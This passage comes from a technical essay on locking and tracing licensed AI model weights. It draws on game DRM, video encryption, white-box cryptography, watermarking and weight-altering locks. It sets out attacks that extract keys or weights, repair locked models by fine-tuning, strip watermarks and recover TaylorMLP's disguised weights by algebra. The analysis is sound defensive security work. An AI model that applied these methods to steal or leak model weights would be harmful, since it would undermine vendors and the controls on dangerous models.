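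The suit may have deterred other people more than voices38. Two weeks later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group behind the bypasses had shut down and that one member had cited legal action as a concern. *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reports that in October the court allowed Denuvo to make nine of the 46 data requests it had wanted to make, while voices38 kept releasing cracks. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that by November 28 the requests had failed to identify the cracker, and that Denuvo planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next.

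A vendor with 200 vetted customers would at least have a list of suspects, but would still have to work out which of them leaked the model.

### What a delay is worth

Even a lock that eventually fails can pay for itself if sales are concentrated in the first few weeks. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina estimated how much Denuvo saves publishers in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*). He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

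Simply comparing games with and without Denuvo would be misleading, because publishers may buy protection for the games they expect to sell best. Volckmann instead compared protected games that crackers defeated early, late or not at all. If the timing is close to random, the difference in sales after a crack reflects piracy and not the quality of the game. heise's *Games* reports some support for this assumption, since expensive or well-reviewed games weren't cracked any sooner than others.

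A crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of revenue, while one after six weeks cost only about 5%, according to Slashdot's summary of the results, *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. So if a game would earn $10 million if it were never cracked, a lock that holds for six weeks instead of failing in the first week is worth about $1.5 million, before subtracting the cost of Denuvo. A crack after 12 weeks made practically no difference to revenue, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection at little cost.

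Reports of the study disagree about the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first 12 weeks. Volckmann had no direct sales data and estimated revenue from user reviews and player counts. Comparing protected games with one another also doesn't measure how many buyers stay away because they dislike Denuvo. The sample ends before 2026, when a release-day bypass could eliminate the valuable first weeks of protection entirely.

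A vendor of AI models could benefit from delay in the same way. If it replaces its model with a better one every six months, a lock that takes six months to break protects most of what it has to sell.

### Encrypted video

A game cracker has to disable checks built into a program without breaking the program. Model weights are easier to separate from their lock, because another inference program can run them once they are decrypted, just as any video player can show a decrypted film. A lock on weights would therefore probably fail sooner than Denuvo's did in its better years, although a specialized medical model would attract fewer attackers than a popular game.

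Many streaming services send films encrypted with Google's Widevine, which releases the key through a license server. Its strongest level, L1, handles the key and the decrypted video inside a trusted execution environment. The weakest, L3, does everything in ordinary software, and services often limit it to lower resolutions. The security researcher David Buchanan announced in January 2019 that he had broken L3. In October 2020 another researcher, Tomer Hadad, published a browser extension that demonstrated his own break of L3.

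Older devices are a further problem. In *WideLeak* (2022), Patat, Sabt and Fouque recovered unprotected video from several streaming services through an Android phone that no longer received security updates. The services could have refused to serve such phones, but that would have cut off paying customers. As a compromise, they limited the resolution, so a leak through L3 would at least be a poor copy. A model vendor could similarly supply a smaller model to customers with less secure hardware.

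High-definition discs show the limits of revocation more clearly. AACS, the encryption system for Blu-ray and HD DVD, let its operators revoke a player's keys by making future discs unreadable to that player. In early 2007, hackers published a key that opened all the discs then on sale. The operators revoked the compromised keys that April and issued new ones, but hackers had found a replacement before the first discs that needed it reached the shops. Even a successful revocation would have protected only new discs, because nobody could re-encrypt the ones people already owned. Similarly, changing a model's content key doesn't affect the files and keys that customers have kept.

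### One working copy is enough

Security engineers call this problem *break once, run everywhere*. Once one skilled person defeats the lock, everybody else needs only a copy of the result. Biddle, England, Peinado and Willman of Microsoft set out the argument in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They assumed that at least a few users will get any popular item in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those people. If so, a lock that stops 999 customers out of 1,000 does little to keep the item out of circulation. The argument is weaker where people can't easily find or exchange copies, and even a poor lock can be useful there.

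The number of recipients matters as much as the quality of the lock. Suppose each of N recipients has a probability p of leaking the model, whether deliberately or through carelessness, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.1%, the results are as follows:

| Recipients, N | Chance of at least one leak |
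|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

To serve 10,000 customers with the same 2% total risk as 20, a vendor would have to reduce p, the risk per customer, from 0.1% to about one in 500,000. The 0.1% is an illustration, and a careful vendor might do better with 20 customers it knows well. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that each customer's risk is independent. When somebody publishes a general method for breaking the lock, as happened with Denuvo, the risk rises for every customer at once.

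How much a leak matters also depends on when it happens. Suppose the lock on a licensed model holds for 12 weeks before an extracted copy appears online. By Volckmann's estimates, a game publisher whose lock held that long would have almost nothing left to lose. But in the earlier pathogen example, the vendor discovers the danger only in the tenth month, long after the copy would have begun to circulate.

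Delay has some value for safety too. If the vendor discovers the danger in the second month, before anybody has extracted the weights, the recall can work. Delay may also give others time to prepare for what the model can do. But the vendor can't assume that no copy exists just because nobody has reported one. Crackers who want credit for defeating a game usually announce it, but a customer who extracts the weights for later use has no reason to.

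Two well-known leaks of AI models began with recipients the developer had approved. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then the files were spreading through a file-sharing network with no central owner who could remove them.

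Meta hadn't encrypted the weights it gave recipients, so the leak is evidence about how recipients behave rather than how well locks work. Encryption might have deterred an impulsive leaker by adding a step, but it wouldn't have stopped an approved researcher who was prepared to copy the weights from the computer's memory.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked weights were rounded to five bits or fewer, so even the largest file was under 50 GB, about a third the size of the 140 GB original. Mistral had watermarked the model, which could help trace a copy but not stop it from running. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the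 uploader consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

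## Making extraction harder and leaks traceable

Software alone can't keep decrypted weights from a customer who controls the machine. It can slow the customer down, and a vendor can mark each copy to trace a leak to its source.

### Obfuscated code and checks for debuggers

*Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. An automatic tool can remove meaningful names, add steps that have no effect, split one calculation across many functions, or translate part of the program into instructions for an invented processor. An attacker who wants to disable a license check then has to work out which of thousands of steps matter.

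Obfuscated code is larger and slower, and its crash reports are harder to interpret, so customers may wait longer for bug fixes. The loss of speed needn't matter much for a licensed model, because nearly all the computation runs on the GPU and the vendor can obfuscate only the code that handles the license and the key. But obfuscation protects the key and the license check better than the weights, which a customer can copy from GPU memory without understanding the client's code.

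Many protected programs also try to detect debuggers. A client can query the operating system, time a short calculation to see whether something paused it, or check its own code for changes, and then stop if the result looks suspicious. SecurityLab's *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* (2026) describes Denuvo as a chain of obstacles in which an attacker who has worked out one mechanism still faces hundreds of checks and false trails.

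These checks rely on information from an operating system that the user controls, so the user can feed them false responses, as the Denuvo bypass did. A client inside a virtual machine is also unlikely to detect that the host is reading its memory. For honest customers, the main problem is false alarms. A hospital may run security software that inspects other programs, and many firms run everything in virtual machines, so a strict client could lock them out.

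### Decrypting one layer at a time

A language model passes each token through a stack of *layers* in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 equal layers of 1.75 GB. The client could keep the weights encrypted in memory, decrypt the first layer, use it, erase the decrypted copy and move on to the second. Only 1.75 GB would be readable at any moment, instead of 140 GB. A thief who gets one snapshot of memory, for example through a cold-boot attack, would have about one eightieth of the model.

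This slows down every token for honest users. The model can't start on the next token until it has finished the last one, so the client has to decrypt all 80 layers again for each token. At 5 GB per second, a layer takes 0.35 seconds and a token takes the 28 seconds calculated earlier. Sixteen processor cores, each running at that speed, would reduce this to 1.75 seconds per token at best, or almost 12 minutes for a 400-token answer. To produce ten tokens per second, the machine would have to decrypt 1,400 GB per second, 280 times the original speed. Users served at the same time can share each decrypted layer, but each of them still waits just as long for a token.

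A faster version leaves 79 layers readable and repeatedly decrypts only one. This adds 0.35 seconds per token, or 140 seconds for the same answer, but an attacker then has to catch only one layer while it is decrypted.

Even the full version doesn't prevent copying, because the weights are the same for every token. An attacker who saves each layer as it appears has the complete model after one token. Any layer they miss appears again with the next token, so an attacker who saved only one new layer per token would have all 80 after 80 tokens, or about 60 words of output.

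Layer-by-layer decryption also exposes the content key for longer, because the client needs it for as long as the model runs. A client that decrypts everything once can wipe the key after loading. An attacker who finds those 32 bytes can decrypt the whole file without collecting any layers.

### Hiding the key inside the code

*White-box cryptography* tries to keep a key secret from someone who can read and change the program that uses it. Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot introduced the approach in 2002. They replaced the steps of a cipher with lookup tables that already incorporate the key, then scrambled the tables. If T is an original table, the program contains

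T′ = O ∘ T ∘ I⁻¹,

where I and O are secret scramblings of the table's input and output. The next table undoes O, so the final result is correct, but the key never appears in memory as a separate number.

The tables make the program much larger and often slower. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) reports that the size increases by orders of magnitude. If white-box decryption ran 100 times slower than the usual 5 GB per second, loading the 140 GB model would take about 47 minutes. The vendor could avoid the delay by using white-box code only to unwrap the content key, but the content key would then appear in memory.

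Even a perfect white-box decryption program would output plaintext weights. It would stop a customer from posting a 32-byte key that opens everyone's copy of the file, so a leaker would have to share the 140 GB of weights or copy the whole decryption program to another machine and use it there. Researchers call the second attack *code lifting*.

In practice, attackers have extracted keys from nearly every published design. Early attacks required detailed knowledge of the tables, which commercial vendors keep secret. In 2016, Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen published *differential computation analysis*, which needs no such knowledge. It adapts a method that recovers keys from a chip's power consumption. The attacker runs the program many times on different inputs and records which memory addresses it uses. They then recover the key one byte at a time:

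1. They guess one of the 256 possible values of the byte.
2. For each input, they calculate what a certain bit inside the cipher would be if the guess were right.
3. They sort the recordings into two groups, according to whether that bit would be 0 or 1.
4. They average each group and compare the averages.

If the guess is right, the two groups' averages differ sharply at the points where the program handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess sorts the recordings practically at random and the averages look alike. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so the attacker tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. The scrambling is meant to hide the difference between the groups, but designers save space by scrambling values in pieces of only four bits, and Alpirez Bock and colleagues proved that this leaves a recognizable pattern for the correct guess.

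One public challenge from 2007 had gone unbroken for five years. The new method broke it with 65 recordings in less than an hour, including the time to download the program. For a later academic design, a laptop collected 500 recordings in about 200 seconds and analyzed them in under 30 seconds. The method failed on a challenge whose designer had also scrambled the program's overall input and output in an unknown way. The researchers broke that challenge only after laboriously undoing its obfuscation. Few products can scramble their input and output like this, because another part of the system has to reverse it.

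The WhibOx contests have tested white-box designs in public since 2017. Designers submit source code containing a hidden key, and anyone may try to extract the key. The first two contests used the AES cipher, and the later ones used ECDSA, a signature method that a device could use to prove its identity to a license server.

| Year | Method | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | Attackers broke all of them; the last held for 28 days |
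| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three outlasted the contest |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | Attackers broke all of them, each within 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Attackers broke all of them; the last held for almost five days |

Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, broke the three entries that had survived the 2019 contest by tracing which values the program combined with one another. They also report that 86% of the 2017 entries were broken within a day. According to the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard, the leading attackers broke 46 of that year's 47 entries, and the rules barred them from attacking their own.

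*ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) explains how one team broke so many entries in 2021. Obfuscation made studying each program by hand far too slow, so the team used attacks it could automate. It broke 32% of the entries just by reading the numbers they passed to a standard arithmetic library, which included secrets in readable form. A licensed client that passes decrypted weights to a standard inference program has the same weakness.

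The contests are harsher than commercial practice in some ways, because entrants had to publish their source code and respect limits on size and running time, while a company can hide its code and change the design after a break. Alpirez Bock and colleagues note that vendors know their products offer no long-term defense and compensate with regular updates. They consider this reasonable for content such as a football broadcast, which loses its value quickly. Model weights, however, stay valuable for months. A vendor could send new white-box code at every 24-hour renewal, but the old code would still decrypt the old encrypted file.

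### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A theorem from 2001 limits how good an obfuscator can be. The full version of that work, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), defines an ideal called a *virtual black box*. Under this ideal, anything a person can efficiently learn from the obfuscated code, they could also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice and seeing only the outputs.

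They construct programs for which this is impossible. Suppose program C contains two long random numbers, α and β. It outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program, runs it on α, and outputs a secret if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs to C and D has practically no chance of guessing α. But someone who has C's code, however obfuscated, can give that code to D and get the secret. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, which no obfuscator can turn into a virtual black box. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does.

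The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and the programs it produces may make occasional errors. But Barak and colleagues call their examples somewhat contrived and leave open whether obfuscation could work for a useful, restricted class of programs. Nobody has settled whether AES decryption with a fixed key belongs to such a class.

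The theorem also allows weaker guarantees. One of them, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, requires that if two programs of equal size behave identically, nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction that relies on well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use.

Even a virtual black box, which could hide the weights and make the license check inseparable from the model, wouldn't stop the customer from copying the entire program. An offline copy would also have to get the date from the customer's clock.

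### AI systems as reverse engineers

Obfuscation slows attackers because understanding the code takes skilled work, much of which AI systems can now do. On SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges built from private programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) compares these OpenAI figures with 55.9% and 68.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

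AI has also succeeded at reverse-engineering commercial software. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes AI reverse-engineering old games, Photoshop and bank mainframe code at record speed. The tools are easy to get. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) covers an open-source project that connects AI coding agents to professional reverse-engineering programs and has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub.

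Heavily obfuscated code is a harder target than most of this software. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) points out that such code looks very different from the ordinary source code that language models train on, so a model may struggle without worked examples. The SRE-Bench scores therefore don't convert directly into the number of days a particular license client would take to crack.

But even a moderate speed-up can undermine a defense that depends on regular updates. If an expert needs 60 days to analyze a client, but has to start again every 30 days because the vendor releases a differently obfuscated one, the expert never finishes. If AI reduces the analysis to three days, the attacker has a working method for 27 days out of every 30. AI also reduces the need for skills whose scarcity had held back game pirates. The vendor can use AI as well, perhaps to produce a new client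 every week, but that doesn't protect weights already extracted through last week's client.

### Marks that identify the customer

Obfuscation takes effort to break but doesn't show who broke it. *Traitor tracing*, which began with pay television, identifies the source of a leak. Each subscriber gets a different decryption key, so if a pirate decoder turns up, the broadcaster can tell whose key it contains and revoke it. Under the protocol described earlier, all customers receive the same content key, so posting it doesn't identify the leaker. Separate keys would make a posted key traceable, but a leaker could post the decrypted weights instead, which contain no key. To trace leaked weights, the vendor has to put a *watermark*, a hidden mark, in the weights themselves.

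Mazouz, De Sousa Trias and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression*, combine encryption with a different watermark for each client. Let b be the client's mark, a string of bits, θ the weights, and X a secret table of random numbers. During training, they add a penalty

E = ‖b − Xᵀθ‖².

Multiplying the weights by X gives one number for each bit of the mark. The penalty pushes those numbers toward the client's bits, while the rest of the training objective keeps the model accurate. To identify a leaked copy, the vendor multiplies the copy's weights by X and reads the mark. In tests on an image-compression model, watermarking and encryption together reduced image quality by 0.2 decibels on average, raised energy use by 2% and lowered the frame rate by 6%.

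Eight bits are enough to give 200 customers different marks, but a longer mark reduces the risk of accusing the wrong customer. If an unrelated model produced 32 random bits, they would match one of the 200 customers' marks about once in 21 million cases.

The vendor needs access to the leaked weights to read this kind of mark. If a thief offers the model as an online service, the vendor can look for a hidden *trigger*, an input that makes only the marked model give a particular response. Huang and colleagues use triggers such as a small square in an unobtrusive part of an image. In their tests, the best method succeeded more than 80% of the time in every case. Their mark identifies the model's owner, so tracing a customer would require a different trigger in each copy.

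Marking every copy separately also means preparing 28 terabytes for 200 customers instead of one shared 140 GB file. If the vendor marked only one 1.75 GB layer, it could publish the other 138.25 GB once and prepare 350 GB of marked layers, one for each customer. But two customers who compared their copies would quickly find which layer to attack.

### Removing a mark, and what tracing achieves

A leaker can try to damage a mark by training the model further, deleting some weights or rounding them. Mazouz and colleagues found that rounding alone tends to destroy ordinary watermarks, so they insert theirs while rounding the weights. This matters in practice because the leaked miqu files contained rounded weights. Two groups have judged the strength of their own schemes. Mazouz and colleagues say that erasing their mark would ruin the quality of the model's images, and Huang and colleagues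 argue that a thief who doesn't know the original mark can only write another over it, which leaves the original readable.

Several customers working together are a greater threat, because the differences between their copies reveal parts of the marks. They can average the copies or mix pieces from each to obscure the marks. Special codes can still identify at least one member of a small group, but they require much longer marks. A substitute trained on the model's answers also lacks any mark that exists only in the weights, although it may be less capable than the original.

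A leaker who can't check whether the mark is gone has to risk being identified. That risk may be enough to deter a customer with a contract and a reputation to protect. If tracing reduced each customer's chance of leaking from 0.1% to 0.02%, the chance of at least one leak among 200 customers would fall from about 18% to 4%. An anonymous member of the public has less to fear, since the mark may lead only to a throwaway account.

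A mark identifies the leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. The customer may have been hacked, or an employee may have acted alone. Since the vendor made all the marked copies, an accused customer can also claim the leak came from the vendor. If a customer extracts the weights for private use, the vendor may never get a copy to examine.

If the vendor traces a leak, it can sue the customer, end the contract and withhold future models, but it can't recall the leaked file.

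## Locks that change the weights themselves

An encrypted model file is useless until someone decrypts it. A vendor can instead alter the weights so that an ordinary program can load and run the model, but the model gives poor answers unless the user supplies a key that undoes the alteration. As with encryption, deleting a license check doesn't help a user without the key.

An early design shows why a vendor might prefer a locked model to give poor answers rather than none. *Premium Access to Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bringer, Chabanne and Guiga, 2020) describes a face-recognition model on a phone, protected by a PIN. If wrong PINs failed, an attacker could try one after another until the model opened. Instead, every PIN produces a working model, so the attacker has to measure the accuracy of each, which took about 15 minutes per PIN. The correct PIN restores 64 of the model's 14 million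 weights. At a setting that admits one impostor in 10,000, the restored model wrongly rejected the real user 0.24% of the time, compared with an average of 0.87% for wrong PINs. Many people would accept the worse model, so later designs try to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

### Scrambling every weight

Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, alter all the weights. From one master key, their program derives a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. It treats the weight as a string of bits, combines it with kᵢ by flipping some of those bits (written ⊕), and looks up the result in S, a fixed substitution table from the AES cipher:

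wᵢ′ = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ].

To unlock the weight, the program reverses the two steps:

wᵢ = S⁻¹[wᵢ′] ⊕ kᵢ.

The locked value wᵢ′ is an ordinary number, so the model still loads. The researchers tested three small image classifiers, each with ten categories. With the correct master key, the models were as accurate as the originals. With 100 random wrong keys, their average accuracy was no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time.

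Deep-Lock is essentially file encryption applied one weight at a time. Its cipher is much simpler than full AES, which repeats its scrambling at least ten times. Anyone who knows a weight's original value can calculate its key, kᵢ = S⁻¹[wᵢ′] ⊕ wᵢ. This is a risk if the vendor adapted a public model and left some of its weights unchanged.

The program unlocks the weights again for every query, so that the readable model doesn't stay in memory. This has the same drawbacks as decrypting one layer at a time. Alam and colleagues measured little delay for their two smaller models and more for the largest, which had 1.25 million weights. The 70-billion-parameter model is 56,000 times as large.

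### Damaging a few important weights

A lock can also ruin a model by changing very few weights. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, begin by measuring the model's error, or *loss*, on 300 labeled images. For each weight in a layer, they calculate how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed. They choose the most influential weight and move it in the direction that increases the loss, by

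η = θ × sign(∂L/∂w) × (max W − min W),

where L is the loss, W is the set of weights in the layer and θ controls the size of the step. They keep the new value within the layer's normal range, so that it doesn't stand out, and repeat the process until the loss is high enough. The key is a list of the altered positions and the amounts added. Unlocking subtracts those amounts.

Suppose a tiny model has the weights 0.8, −0.2 and 0.1. It multiplies each weight by the matching measurement of a picture and adds the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A cat picture has the measurements (2, 1, 1) and a dog picture has (−2, 1, 1).

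| Model | Weights | Cat picture | Dog picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, −0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, "cat" | −1.7, "dog" |
| Locked | −0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.3, "dog" | 0.1, "cat" |

The first weight has the most influence, and lowering it makes both answers worse. The weights span a range of 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1. With θ = 0.9, the change is −0.9, which moves the first weight to −0.1 and makes both answers wrong. The key, (1, −0.9), records the weight's position and the change. Subtracting the change gives −0.1 − (−0.9) = 0.8, the original weight. The real method takes many smaller steps, with θ = 0.07. Altering 48 of 23.4 million weights reduced a traffic-sign model's accuracy from 94.85% to 6.94%.

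AdaLoc, the November 2025 method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, removes important weights instead of shifting them. A layer consists of units called neurons, each with its own weights. AdaLoc ranks the neurons by the total size of their weights, ignoring minus signs. It saves the weights of the top 5% as the key and replaces them with zeros in the released file. Without the key, two tested models did little better than guessing. An image model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 1.2% on a test with 100 categories, and a language model that sorted news into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

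The paper explains this collapse with a bound on how much the model's output can vary. If the output barely varies, different inputs produce nearly the same result. Assuming the weights behave like independent random numbers, zeroing the largest weights, a fraction α of those in each of L layers, multiplies the bound's main term by at most (1 − α)ᴸ. For a 152-layer model and α = 5%, that factor is at most 0.95¹⁵², or about 0.0004.

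AdaLoc's main advantage is that the vendor can update the model without locking it again. The vendor retrains only the withheld weights, so customers keep the same locked file and receive new values for the same positions. For the 140 GB model, 5% of the weights would take up about 7 GB, whereas a content key takes up 32 bytes. In most of the image tests, this limited retraining worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but it did worse on some language tasks. In one test on tweets, accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 74.5% for full retraining.

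### Repairing a locked model by training it

An attacker without the key can *fine-tune* the locked model, which means training it further on their own examples. If the lock has damaged only a few weights, the rest still contain most of what the model learned, and a little more training may repair the damage.

Deep-Lock changes every weight, and it resisted this attack best. An attacker with 10% of the training data never got any of the three models to do better than guessing. The same share was enough to reach 82% and 79% accuracy against an earlier lock. But in one of the tests, 10% meant 6,000 labeled pictures, and an attacker could get much better results by training a small network from scratch on those. So although the experiment shows that the locked file was useless to the attacker, it doesn't show that the attacker couldn't get a working model.

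AdvParams and AdaLoc gave these results on standard image collections:

| Lock and image collection | With key | Without key | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams, Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 10.4% | 51.1% |
| AdvParams, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 10.9% | 43.8% |
| AdvParams, GTSRB | 94.9% | 6.9% | 61.7% |
| AdaLoc, Fashion-MNIST | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| AdaLoc, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
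| AdaLoc, CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The AdvParams attacker had 10% of the test images, and the AdaLoc attacker had up to 20% of the relevant data. Accuracy was still rising when Xue and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds of training, although they call their lock robust. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose seven percentage points in the last ten rounds. They also tested an attacker who knew the method and repeated its calculations to guess which weights to repair. That attacker reached 56% to 64% accuracy and could presumably have raised it by fine-tuning.

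*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* reports a more damaging result for AdvParams. After retraining for CIFAR-10, a model locked with AdvParams reached 91.8% accuracy without its key, and models under two similar locks reached 80.1% and 93.4%. AdaLoc stayed at 10.0%, but this is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because its update changed only the withheld weights and removing the key also removed the update. The fine-tuning figures in the table are a better test of an attack.

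Even those figures may overstate AdaLoc's protection. A fifth of CIFAR-10's training set is 10,000 labeled pictures, enough to train an ordinary network from scratch to well above 26.6% accuracy, so a more skilled attacker might have done better. Attackers can also see which weights are missing, because those weights are set to zero. The paper accepts this because the missing values are still secret, but it doesn't test attackers who use their knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses those weights.

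None of these experiments locked a chatbot, either. Labeled pictures can be scarce, but a language model can train on ordinary text, which anyone can collect in huge quantities. An attacker may therefore find it easier to get training data for a locked language model than for a specialized medical model.

### After the first unlock

Deep-Lock, AdvParams and AdaLoc all restore the original weights before the model computes its answers, so a customer who can read the machine's memory can copy those weights during one authorized session. With AdvParams, the customer can also subtract the unlocked weights from the locked ones to get the key. That key is a list of 48 positions and numbers, which is as easy to share as a content key and would unlock every copy the vendor had locked in the same way.

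The scheme in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, which binds a model to the user's key, has a similar problem. A tool that observed the running program extracted 48.9% of the weights both with and without that binding, though those weights alone aren't a working model.

*LoREnc* (2026), a lock for image generators and other large models, limits what an authorized customer receives. The vendor removes part of the original weights W and never sends that part to the customer. The customer's keys combine with the stored numbers to give W + BA, where BA is a small adaptation for a particular use. This protects the vendor's general-purpose model, because the customer never has W by itself. But someone who controls the machine can save W + BA, the adapted model the customer licensed.

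None of these locks has an expiry date. A compliant client could put the damaged weights back when a license ends, but a customer who had saved the key could repair them again. Old AdaLoc keys are particularly durable because updates leave the rest of the file unchanged, so a key from the first month will still restore the first month's model a year later. The vendor can only withhold later updates from that customer.

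### Weights that give the right answers slowly

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, propose a lock that affects speed instead of accuracy. Anyone can run the released model on private data and get correct answers, but has to ask the developer for the original weights to run it at full speed. Their method, TaylorMLP, disguises some of the weights in each layer of a language model. In simplified form, that part of the layer calculates

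y = W × A(z + b) + c,

where z depends on the input, W, b and c are weights, and A is a fixed curve called the *activation function*. A *Taylor series* approximates a curve near a chosen point, z₀, using its height, slope and higher derivatives at that point. TaylorMLP replaces W and b with the numbers

Θₙ = W × A⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!,

where A⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of A, and adds c to Θ₀. The user's program then calculates

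y ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² + …

Each extra term makes the model more accurate but slower. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model matched its original accuracy with terms up to the fourth power, but took 0.134 seconds per token instead of 0.031. At that speed, a 400-token answer takes 54 seconds instead of 12. Mistral-7B needed terms up to the eighth power and ran almost nine times slower.

Such a delay could make the model unattractive for a large commercial service, but someone who wants one dangerous answer can wait a minute. Access also doesn't expire, because the slow version works indefinitely and an authorized customer receives the original weights. Wang and colleagues recommend a watermark to detect misuse once the customer has those weights.

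They also tested whether an attacker could rebuild the disguised weights by training. The attacker replaced these weights with random numbers, then trained the model on labeled examples or on the original model's outputs. Both attempts failed badly. With labeled examples, Mistral-7B reached only 7.8% average accuracy, compared with 46.1% for the original. But this attacker did not use the most useful evidence, the published Θ values.

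Yang and colleagues used those values to recover the weights by algebra. Let u = z₀ + b. Every Θₙ for a given weight contains the same W, so dividing one by another cancels it and leaves an equation for u. For example, suppose A(u) = u², W = 3 and u = 2, and ignore c. The slope of u² is 2u, so the released file contains

Θ₀ = 3 × 2² = 12 and Θ₁ = 3 × (2 × 2) = 12.

The attacker knows the formula for A but not W or u. The ratio Θ₀/Θ₁ equals u²/(2u), or u/2. Since the ratio is 1, u = 2 and W = 12/2² = 3. Real activation functions are more complicated, but a computer can solve the corresponding equations numerically.

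The attack recovered at least 99.76% of the disguised weights in each of six models to within 1% of their original values. Attacking the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22. The attacker needed no key, training data or authorized session.

Yang and colleagues also define exactly what a secure release should prevent. Under the first definition, an attacker with limited computing power can't recover the original weights. Under the second, the attacker can't get the same answers with less computation than the released model needs. Under the third, an attacker given two possible originals can't tell which one the vendor used to make the release. TaylorMLP fails all three, since someone who has recovered the weights can run them at full speed and compare them with the two candidates. The researchers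 attacked no other scheme. They point out that a developer who has published a model in a broken format can't easily switch to a better one.

### Permission for every question

The key to an altered model normally unlocks it for every question. Cheng and colleagues want the owner to authorize each input separately. In their ideal scheme, OML (short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal"), the user has the model and an input x. The user's machine calculates h(x), a code that depends on the input, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key k to create a token for that input:

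pₓ = σ(h(x), k).

The model gives a good answer to an input x only if the user also supplies the token pₓ, which doesn't work for any other input. The user must not be able to forge a token or build a version of the model that works without tokens.

A lock like this would survive an authorized use, because the user would have unlocked only one answer, not the whole model. It would also make expiry simple, because the owner would stop issuing tokens and the user's clock wouldn't matter. Tokens the user had already received would still work, but only for the same inputs. However, the user would need a connection for every new input.

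Even the ideal version has limits, because a user can train a substitute on the authorized answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized queries. They also show that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can train a good copy with a number of answers proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

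where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the attacker will accept and δ is the chance of failure. An attacker who wants to halve ε needs about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many answers each customer gets, and customers who pool their answers could get around an individual limit.

Building the lock is harder than defining it. Cheng and colleagues consider embedding the permission check in the model's calculations and obfuscating the combined calculations, which adds little delay but has no proof of security. They also consider homomorphic encryption, with the owner decrypting each approved answer. This method has a strong mathematical basis, but the model would typically run 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The owner could also read the answers, which makes the method unsuitable for a hospital that wants to keep patient data to itself.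 Other options rely on protected hardware.

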